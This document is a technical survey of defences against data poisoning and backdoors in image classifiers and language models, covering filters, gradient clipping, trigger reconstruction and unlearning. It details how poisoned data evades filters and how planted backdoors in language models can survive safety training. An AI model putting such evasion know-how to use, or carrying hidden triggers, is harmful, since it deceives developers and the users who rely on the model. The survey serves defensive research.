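| MNIST | 96.6 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 81.9 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 76.6 | – |

In the MNIST network, private training made the first layer's ReLU activations about three times as large as ordinary training did. Switching to tanh brought them back to roughly the level of the ordinarily trained ReLU network. The increase therefore came from combining ReLU with private training, and the measurement doesn't show that ReLU activations grow too large in ordinary training.

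Papernot and colleagues did not poison any data. In these comparisons, clipping and noise provide the privacy guarantee, which is the same for both networks. The bounded function, tanh, changes how much accuracy is lost under that guarantee, not the strength of the guarantee.

*Exploring Machine Learning Privacy/Utility trade-off from a hyperparameters Lens* (2023) studies an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in the training set. A bounded ReLU lowered the attack's success by almost 10% in a larger CIFAR-10 model, but neither bounded ReLU nor tanh helped in a simple model. This is at best indirect evidence about poisoning, because a network may reveal less about individual training examples and still learn a pattern that hundreds of them share.

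### Bounded activations against altered inputs

Most research on bounded activations as a defence concerns adversarial inputs rather than poisoning. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer under ReLU, and that a ceiling on each neuron's output limits this growth. The ceiling must be low enough that some activations would otherwise exceed it, since below it a bounded ReLU behaves like an ordinary one.

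The tent function's output is highest when its input is zero and falls to zero on both sides, so a large positive or negative input switches the neuron off. The paper that introduced it reports an average accuracy of 91.8% on MNIST against six attacks in which the attacker knows the network, over 15 percentage points higher than earlier methods.

Larger tests gave less support to bounded activations. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested networks trained partly on adversarial images. Against the mildest version of an attack that alters an image in several steps, the tanh network classified 35.8% of images correctly and the ReLU network 30.2%. Against the strongest version, tanh scored 0.9% and ReLU 1.6%. Tanh was also 10 to 13 percentage points worse against a simpler one-step attack. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*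 (2025) compares eleven functions in a ResNet-18, including HardTanh, which limits its output to between −1 and 1. ReLU gave the best combination of accuracy on clean and adversarial images.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) is closer to poisoning, though its networks learned only from clean data. It tested whether a program could prove that no 3-by-3-pixel patch would act as a trigger. For networks of the same size, the proof succeeded more often with ReLU and sigmoid than with tanh. Boundedness doesn't explain that ranking, because sigmoid and tanh are both bounded. A failed proof doesn't mean that a working patch exists.

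Even a bound that works against adversarial inputs may achieve little against poisoning, because training can enlarge the weights to compensate.

### Attacks that switch ReLU neurons off

ReLU has a different weakness with negative inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum is negative for every training example, its output and slope are both zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. Such a neuron is called dead, and an attacker can try to create dead neurons.

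Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, silenced neurons, making them output zero, by rearranging a network's random starting weights. In one layer, they gathered the lowest weights, mostly negative, into some of the neurons, which silenced those neurons when the inputs were positive. In the next layer, they put low weights on the neurons that were still active and high weights on the silent ones. For example, if a neuron has a weight of −0.5 on an active neuron that outputs 1, and +0.5 on a silent one, its sum is −0.5 and it is silenced too. Rearranging the weights doesn't change their average or spread, so both look normal. The attack cut accuracy on MNIST from over 98% to 50%, but it requires control of the starting weights and involves no poisoned data.

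Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to get a similar effect through the training data. Their first attack changes only the order of the examples. It repeatedly picks, from a pool of 5,000 MNIST images, the one whose training step leaves the lowest total weight in a chosen layer. Putting 100 such images first lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

The poisoning attacks by Li and colleagues begin with a copy of the network that the attacker has pushed into a bad state, either by ordering the data or by using the rearrangement from Grosse and colleagues. The attacker computes the gradient for one digit in that state and searches for artificial images whose gradient points the same way. Li and colleagues added 200 of these images, all labeled as the same digit, to the 60,000 clean ones. The victim started from its own random weights and shuffled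 the data. In most runs, accuracy after five epochs was about 86% to 88%, compared with 96% without poison.

It isn't clear that dead neurons caused this drop. Li and colleagues report overall accuracy, not how many of the victim's neurons died, and a network that failed on one of the ten digits would also lose about 10 points. When they added 200 images for every digit, ten times as much poison, the network recovered to nearly its clean accuracy. Each result comes from a single run on one small network.

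Even if the explanation is right, bounding the output would not be the obvious remedy, because sigmoid and tanh are nearly flat at both ends and their neurons can also stop learning. Grosse and colleagues describe an attack on sigmoid networks as well. Li and colleagues mention LeakyReLU as a possible remedy but did not test it. LeakyReLU keeps a slope when its input is negative, and it is unbounded in both directions.

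### Activation functions in language models

Language models rarely use plain ReLU. GELU is among the functions that *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) lists for them. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums, a and b, from the same input and multiplies them:

output = a · sigmoid(a) · b

SwiGLU's output is about 100 for a = b = 10 and about 400 for a = b = 20, so it can grow with the square of its input, faster than ReLU.

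Normalization layers only partly limit these signals. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token. In the usual design, each layer reads a normalized copy of the list and adds its output to the original. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the numbers by the square root of the average of their squares. In a list of 4,096 numbers, no normalized value can exceed √4,096 = 64 before the model multiplies it by a learned factor. The original list and the sums inside a layer have no such limit, since they depend on the weights.

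Normalization can even help a large signal drown out the others. RMSNorm leaves the list (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The large value shrinks to 2, but the other three also shrink fiftyfold. If a trigger produced the 100, the features of the clean text would have little effect on the next layer.

Some recent designs bound the signal more directly. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, clamp values inside SwiGLU. Limiting both of SwiGLU's inputs to a magnitude of 7, for example, would keep its output from exceeding 49. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues also proposed replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which applies tanh(αx) to each number separately, then a learned scale and shift. With α = 0.5, the tanh step turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (1, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46), so the large value no longer shrinks the others as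 it would under normalization. That might make it harder for a trigger to override the other signals, though an attacker could still spread the trigger's signal over many numbers.

The poisoning experiments on language models don't test whether bounded activations make poisoning harder. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in Pythia, which uses GELU, and in Llama 3.1, which uses SwiGLU, but they varied the data and not the architecture. Researchers would have to train matched models with and without a clamp or Dynamic Tanh to learn whether either one raises the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs.

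### The cost in accuracy and training speed

In *UNIT*'s comparison, tanh lowered clean accuracy by about 4 percentage points and sigmoid by about 14. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tanh lowered it by 3 points, from 77.5% to 74.5%. In the small networks of Papernot and colleagues, tanh reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 points when training without privacy protections. This pattern is consistent with gradients shrinking over many layers, which hurts deep networks most.

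The bound is probably not the only reason bounded activations lose accuracy. In the Rutgers comparison, the unbounded function Tanhshrink, x − tanh(x), reached 91.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.10% for ReLU. Tanhshrink is nearly flat around zero, so it too passes back small gradients. ReLU6 keeps ReLU's slope of 1 up to its ceiling, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* does not list it among the functions that lost 2% to 3% of clean accuracy.

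Bounded functions can also slow training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that a four-layer network with ReLU reached a training error of 25% on CIFAR-10 six times as fast as the same network with tanh. Batch normalization and better starting weights have since made deep tanh networks easier to train, so the gap may be smaller today.

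## Tests of defences that filter the data or limit each example's effect

A developer can also defend the training process without changing the activation functions, either by removing suspicious examples or by limiting how far any one example can move the weights. Filters have removed nearly all the poisoned examples in tests where the attacker didn't try to hide them, but several attacks designed to evade filters have succeeded. Limiting each example's influence works well against a single extreme example but less well against many examples that move the weights in the same direction.

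### Removing outliers

The simplest filters are based on the assumption that an example has to look unusual to do much damage. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five of them in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each scores every training example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The five scores are the distance from the class average, the distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages, the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor, the size of the part of the example that lies outside the data's main directions of variation, and the example's loss under a model trained on all the data.

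These filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. They then designed attacks to pass all five filters, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The table gives test errors in percent. The poisoned figure is the error with the best filter tested on that dataset.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 3 | 24 |
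| IMDB (film reviews) | 12 | 29 |
| MNIST (digits) | 7.5 | 13.7 |

The attacks work partly because the poisoned examples make each other look normal. A single example far from all the others has a distant fifth-nearest neighbor, but if the attacker adds six identical copies, that distance is zero for each of them. The model also tends to fit a tight group more closely than a single example, which lowers the loss of every example in the group. A few examples can hardly shift some filters, such as those based on distance from the class average. Against these, the attacker looks for the most damaging examples that stay within the cut-off.

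All the models were linear, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Without the test data, the strongest attack still raised the Enron error to 19%. The attacks depended more on knowledge of the training procedure, since the filter based on loss prevented much of the damage when the victim used a different loss function or made only one pass through the data. A stronger penalty on large weights generally made these attacks more harmful, because the model could no longer fit the clean and poisoned data together. In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a stronger penalty slowed backdoor learning.

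### Activation clustering

Backdoors are hard to find in raw pixels, since a small sticker changes an image less than a new background does. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) examined the trained network's activations instead. They assume that the network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it might label a real speed-limit sign correctly because of the number on it, but give a poisoned stop sign the same label because it has the usual features of a stop sign plus the sticker.

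The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each class, the defender reduces these activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which chooses the groups to keep examples as close as possible to their group's average.

K-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas digit classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain without the suspicious group and then classify that group with the new network. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

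With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs when 15% or 33% of the target class was poisoned, or on film reviews when 10% was. The attacker had added a signature to positive reviews and labeled them negative. The smaller group contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

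### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same assumption but do not split the class into groups. They find the direction v in which the class's features vary most and give each example the score

((its features − the class average) · v)²

Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned 5% of the class is centered 10 units away. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the line between the two centers, bringing it to 5.75. The variance in other directions is 1, so v points along that line. A typical poisoned example then scores about 90 and a typical clean one about 1.

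The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and trains again. If the limit is 500 images, the filter removes 750, at least 250 of them clean. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 clean images. Success rates are in percent.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after |
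|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

After filtering, the success rates were close to those of a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter missed the most images when the network had learned the backdoor least well. The method in *MM-BD* also worked less well on weak backdoors.

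Tran and colleagues also found that the feature vectors of poisoned and clean images differed somewhat in length, but the two ranges overlapped substantially. Projecting the features onto v separated the images much better. The direction of the activations was therefore a better sign of poisoning than their overall size, although a few individual neurons could still have had very large outputs.

The defence *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same projection without squaring it and flags scores far above the average. Because the sign of v is arbitrary, this version could miss a poisoned group that falls on the negative side.

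### When the poisoned group does not stand out

Both methods have more trouble as the poisoned share of a class, p, gets smaller. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

σ × √(6/p)

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. A rough calculation gives a similar rule for k-means. Cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half reduces the average squared distance to the group averages by about 0.64σ², while splitting off the poison reduces it by p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the groups. K-means isolates the poison only if the second reduction is larger. The table gives the distances in multiples of σ.

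| Poisoned share of the class | K-means, rough estimate | Spectral signatures, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 77 |

The guarantee is conservative, so spectral signatures may work at shorter distances. In both columns, however, a share 100 times smaller requires about ten times the distance.

Spectral signatures can also fail when clean examples vary too much. If the clean features in the earlier example had a variance of 9 in some other direction, perhaps because of differences in background, v would point in that direction instead. The poisoned examples would have ordinary scores, and the filter would remove mostly clean ones. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs such a case, where filtering can only increase the poisoned share. SPECTRE, developed after spectral signatures, first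 estimates the spread of the clean data and rescales the features so that this spread is equal in every direction. The estimate must be robust to the poisoned examples, because rescaling by the spread of the mixed data would also hide the poison's direction.

Such failures have occurred in experiments. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that neither method found a separate poisoned group at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even when the researchers specified which class to search. The poisoned images in that attack have correct-looking labels and features close to those of the target class. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same attack rarely worked when they tested different attacks under the same rules, and missing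 a weak attack does the defender little harm.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) provide more serious evidence in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They designed poisoned data that kept the network from relying on the trigger alone. The poisoned and clean examples no longer formed clearly separate groups, yet the backdoor still worked well and clean accuracy hardly changed. Their attacker controls only the data, unlike the attackers who suppressed large margins or activations in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If a backdoor can work without a trigger signal that overwhelms all others, a defence that looks for such a signal will miss some backdoors.

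### What every filter has to assume

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can recognize backdoors in general, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some ImageNet photographs of cats, producing plausible training images, and left the labels unchanged. The network learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its prediction towards "cat". Some triggers arise without an attacker. In CIFAR-10 networks, adding antlers to an image of another animal makes the prediction "deer" more likely.

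A defender has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's internal representations. Other filters rely on the trigger being small, or on the poison not helping the network classify clean examples. A clean-label attack can violate the latter assumption. Even certified defences work well only if the network can classify accurately using features that many examples share.

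Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature improves the network's output on other examples that have it. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabeled those images, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their practical filter approximates the measure with less computation.

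One argument for assuming that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature in the data is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a filter would have no basis for singling out the attacker's. But an attacker only needs a trigger that works, not the best possible one. A filter that removes the images with the strongest feature might delete useful images of antlers and leave a weaker planted trigger in place.

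### Capping each example's gradient

Instead of deciding which examples are poisoned, a defender can limit the effect of all of them. Gradient clipping replaces an example's gradient g with

g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

where C is the largest length allowed. With C = 1, a gradient of length 1,000 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean examples with a gradient of 0.5 for some weight and one poisoned example with a gradient of −1,000. Without clipping, the average gradient is about −9.5, so the poisoned example determines which way the weight moves. Clipping each example's gradient changes the average to about +0.49, so the weight moves in the direction set by the clean examples.

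Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured whether poisoned examples produce unusual gradients. In one test, they overlaid pictures of coats on 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added the results to 10,800 clean training images. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones. The gap in length was larger when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients had become small. They concluded that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce differences in their direction, an approach they call gradient shaping.

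They tested this with differentially private training, using the combination of clipping and noise that Papernot and colleagues used. The training halved the loss of accuracy from random mislabeling and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned example. An attacker who could add more examples could still succeed, but needed more of them than without the defence. A strong attack on overall accuracy, which the researchers consider unrealistic, also still worked.

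Clipping limits each example separately, so the effects of many poisoned examples can still add up. In the toy model, clipping reduces each poisoned example's effect on the sticker's weight, but clean examples contribute nothing to that weight's gradient and so do not counteract the poison. Adding noise does not fully solve this either. If every step adds noise of typical size 1 to a weight's total gradient, the noise adds up to only about 10 over 100 steps because much of it cancels, while one poisoned example per step, each contributing a gradient of 1 in the same direction, adds up to 100.

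The formal privacy guarantee weakens in a similar way. In its simplest form, adding or removing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For k examples, the factor is e^(kε). Suppose a network trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of misclassifying the attacker's target, and ε = 1. One poisoned example can raise this to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack.

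*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares a sudden attack with a gradual one. The attacker can watch the model during training and manipulate successive updates, which gives far more control than planting files before training. The ResNet-18 classified 83.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attack. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, in percent, for different limits on gradient length.

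| Attack | No limit | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned batch, strongest setting | 10.2 | 72.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| 1,000 prepared steps, mildest setting | 33.8 | 33.8 | 74.0 | 82.7 |
| 1,000 prepared steps, strongest setting | 11.2 | 21.2 | 61.9 | 76.6 |

With a clipping limit of 1, a single poisoned batch had almost no effect. In the gradual attack, the preparation left accuracy roughly intact but made the model so sensitive that one ordinary batch then caused the damage. A limit of 0.1 gave better protection, but Pang and colleagues also found that clipping slows training.

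Clipping and noise together lowered accuracy in Papernot and colleagues' private training, by 15 percentage points for the ReLU network on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues found some protection even with settings too weak to provide meaningful privacy, so a defender concerned only with poisoning might be able to use less noise.

Gradient clipping also tests the argument that ReLU lets a poisoned example dominate training through a huge gradient, because it sets the same maximum gradient for ReLU and tanh. The backdoor still usually worked in the networks that Wang and colleagues trained with clipping and noise, so extreme gradients were not necessary for that backdoor. Large activations might have helped it in the finished network, however.

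### Data augmentation

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their images because this usually improves accuracy. The alterations can also disrupt poison that depends on exact pixel values. For example, feature collision succeeded much less often when Schwarzschild and colleagues added random cropping and flipping and switched to plain gradient descent.

Patch triggers withstand augmentation better. Tran and colleagues used augmentation that flipped and shifted the triggers along with the images, and the network still learned most of the backdoors. Shifting a trigger can even train the network to recognize it in more places.

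Stronger augmentation combines images. Mixup blends two images and their labels. If the program mixes 30% of a poisoned image labeled "dog" with 70% of a clean airplane, a pixel change of 8 shrinks to 2.4, and the new label is 30% dog and 70% airplane. This could make a carefully constructed clean-label image ineffective. A simple backdoor may survive, however, because the blended example still trains the network to associate a trigger at 30% strength with a label of 30% dog. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with part of another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. It sometimes covers the trigger, but the network also trains on other copies where the trigger is visible.

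### Filtering text for language models

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare examples that share a label, so they suit labeled text or code better and do not apply directly to pre-training, which uses unlabeled documents. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), all the tested backdoors in code models worked every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. That is a far larger share of the training data than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiment.

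If an average clean document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model in that experiment was trained on about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A classifier that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. People could hardly check them all, but the developer could delete them and lose only 0.1% of the data.

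Catching enough of the poison is therefore a bigger obstacle than avoiding false alarms. The developer has to build a classifier that recognizes poison without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work. If the attacker planted 2,500 documents, the filter would have to remove 96% to leave 100.

The content of poisoned documents affects how hard they are to recognize. Souly and colleagues' documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a filter for text quality could plausibly detect. They mixed the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a filter would catch them. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, which a quality filter should be much less likely to reject.

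Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, would stop an attacker who posts the same page 250 times. It would probably miss the documents in the 250-document experiment, because each combined different ordinary text with different random tokens, so they shared little besides the trigger. A developer could also make planting documents harder by accepting text only from selected sites or limiting how much comes from each one. However, an attacker could spread the documents over many sites, and strict selection would exclude much useful text.

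Attribution methods trace a model's output back to the training documents that contributed most to it. One approach compares the gradient of the suspicious output with the gradient of each document, corrected for the curvature of the loss. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an exact comparison would involve about 260 million document gradients, each with 13 billion numbers. Retraining on many random subsets, as Khaddaj and colleagues did with small image classifiers, would take far more computation.

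Attribution also requires a suspicious output to trace, which a backdoored model produces only when someone uses the trigger. Once the developer knows a rare trigger word, an ordinary text search can find every document that contains it. Attribution would be more useful for poison without a distinctive phrase, such as documents that repeat a false claim in many different wordings.

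## Tests of methods that find and remove a backdoor after training

Only someone who trains the model can use filters and gradient clipping. Someone who downloads a finished model typically has its weights and a small set of clean examples for testing, but not the training data. They can search the model for a backdoor or apply a repair that should disable any backdoor it contains.

### Silencing idle neurons

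*Fine-Pruning* (2018) assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images starts to fall. A neuron that averages 0.01 on clean images but outputs 20 when the trigger is present would be among the first removed. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images, which restores some accuracy and changes weights that the backdoor may still use.

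An attacker who controls training can get around pruning by making the backdoor use neurons that clean images also activate. *Fine-Pruning* tested its defence against both an ordinary attacker and one who anticipated pruning. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, the defence completely disabled the backdoor in most cases. When the attacker accepted any wrong answer on a traffic sign, the defence cut the attack success rate from 99% to 29% for the ordinary attacker and from 90% to 37% for the one who anticipated pruning. Fine-tuning alone worked equally well against the attacker who anticipated pruning.

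Both steps did worse in later tests. In the 2019 study *Neural Cleanse*, a traffic-sign network quickly lost accuracy as its idle neurons were pruned, and brief fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened backdoors planted through the training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (a different group from Wang, Miller and Kesidis, who developed activation clipping) tried to recover the trigger. They treat a backdoor as a shortcut to its target class. Making a network assign every image to one class normally requires large changes to the images, but if a backdoor targets that class, the changes need be no larger than the trigger.

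For each class, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the image keeps its own pixel, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimize

loss for the class under test + λ × sum of the mask values

over the clean images. The first term pushes all the images into the class, and the second keeps the mask small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in the class.

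The defender then checks whether one class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 90. The median size is 70, and the masks' distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 20, so the median distance is 10. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, so the smallest mask has an index of 58/14.8, or about 3.9. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median size and its index exceeds 2.

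The index was above 3 in all six backdoored networks, which recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, and below 2 in their clean counterparts. The backdoors were strong, since the researchers had poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data for four of the networks. In a backdoored network trained to recognize 1,283 faces, the method flagged 23 other classes along with the target class.

The other two networks were backdoored with the Trojan attack, which retrains a trained network with a trigger designed to strongly activate particular neurons. The reconstructed triggers for these networks were much smaller than the originals and in a different part of the image, but they still activated the backdoor. A defender may therefore find a working trigger without finding the one the attacker used.

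Wang, Yao and colleagues also ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger raised their activations. The top 1% were on average 4 to 12 times as active on triggered images as on clean ones, and they could sustain the backdoor even with the rest of the layer silenced. But in the traffic-sign network, the defender had to silence about 30% of the layer's neurons to disable the backdoor, because other neurons could take over from the top 1%.

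Retraining worked better than silencing neurons. The defender takes a set of clean images about 10% the size of the training set, adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, keeps the correct labels, and retrains the model for one epoch. The table gives the original trigger's attack success rates in percent.

| Network | Before | Retrained with reconstructed trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
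|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Trojan attack, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Trojan attack, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone removed or nearly removed the Trojan backdoors, which depend on a few strongly excited neurons, but not the backdoors learned from poisoned data.

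The method assumes that the trigger is small and that few classes are targets. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, it could not detect a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. A trigger that works only on images from certain classes is also harder to find, because the method searches for a pattern that works on images from every class. The chessboard and blended-picture triggers in the clipping experiments cover the whole image, so a search for a small mask is poorly suited to finding them.

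### Retraining without knowing the trigger

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, is a method for removing backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images and uses it as the "teacher". The original network, the "student", then trains on the same images with a loss that also penalizes differences between the two networks' attention maps. An attention map adds up the size of the activations at each position in the image, so it shows which areas affect a layer most.

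The trigger never appears in this training. NAD therefore assumes that fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and that copying the teacher's attention on clean images also changes the student's response to triggered ones. The paper reports that NAD was far more effective than fine-tuning or pruning. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy. Their own version also compares how attention maps from different layers relate to one another. In the best of their results across six attacks, they report an attack success rate 94.85% lower than NAD's.

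*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, which trains the network against the worst trigger it can find:

minimize over θ: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of the average loss on x + δ with the correct labels

Here θ is the network's weights and δ is one pattern added to every clean image. I-BAU searches for the δ that causes the most errors, changes the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats. Like the attacker's problem in *MetaPoison*, this problem has two levels. The worst pattern depends on the weights, and I-BAU's gradient accounts for this.

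I-BAU assumes that adding a single pattern of limited size to every image approximates the real trigger well enough. The chessboard trigger is exactly such a pattern, which may explain why I-BAU nearly removed the backdoor in the clipping experiments, while clipping often did not. The I-BAU paper claims that the method was the only defence to work against all eleven attacks tested. I-BAU needed as few as 100 clean images and took 7.35 seconds on average in the standard case of one trigger and one target class. The large comparison by Dunnett and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about such claims for new repair methods.

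### Unlearning identified poison

An owner who still has the training data and knows which examples are poisoned can retrain without them. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods meant to achieve the same result with less. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods, using all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training compute for each.

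Some methods continue training on the clean data, with or without added noise, or retrain only the last layers. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the poisoned examples. Other methods combine gradient ascent with training on clean data, or shrink the weights that matter most for the poisoned examples.

For an availability attack on a ResNet-18, the table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. A network retrained without the poison reached 89.24%.

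| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Continued training on clean data | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Continued training of last layers | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |

SCRUB trains the network to match its earlier outputs on clean data and to depart from them on the poisoned data. It undid much of the damage from this attack, according to the figures in Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper, although the text says it completely fails. Continuing to train on clean data undid most of the damage. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

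Unlearning did worse against attacks on particular predictions. No method fully removed the effect of gradient matching on the ResNet-18, or of a backdoor that made GPT-2 misclassify film reviews containing the word "Disney". Gradient ascent weakened the image attack somewhat but lowered clean accuracy by well over 10 percentage points. The image result rests on a small sample, since the attack had worked on only about 29 of 100 targets before unlearning.

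The researchers looked for harmless traces by adding random noise to 750 training images and measuring how strongly the trained network's gradients still correlated with that noise. A score of zero would mean no trace. Continued training with noisy updates reduced the average score from 0.346 to 0.234, leaving about two thirds of the effect.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. They support both ideas with experiments on linear models. The toy model is an extreme case of the second idea, since further training on its clean examples leaves the sticker's weight unchanged. The second idea would also explain why *Neural Cleanse* needed the reconstructed trigger to remove most of its backdoors.

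Other tests had more success with simpler attacks. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied the case where a model's owner can identify only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining without those examples can fail because the new model learns the same backdoor from the ones that remain. If too few remain, retraining should still work. Their unlearning method removed triggers more reliably than the older method it builds on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the older method failed on their attacks, which they describe as more adversarial. *MUBox* (2025) reports that success depends heavily on the type of attack and its settings.

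### Safety training and scanners for language models

Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from language models. It nearly removed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor from Pythia, but not the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted. A more promising method resembles I-BAU, but alters the model's internal activations instead of its input and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

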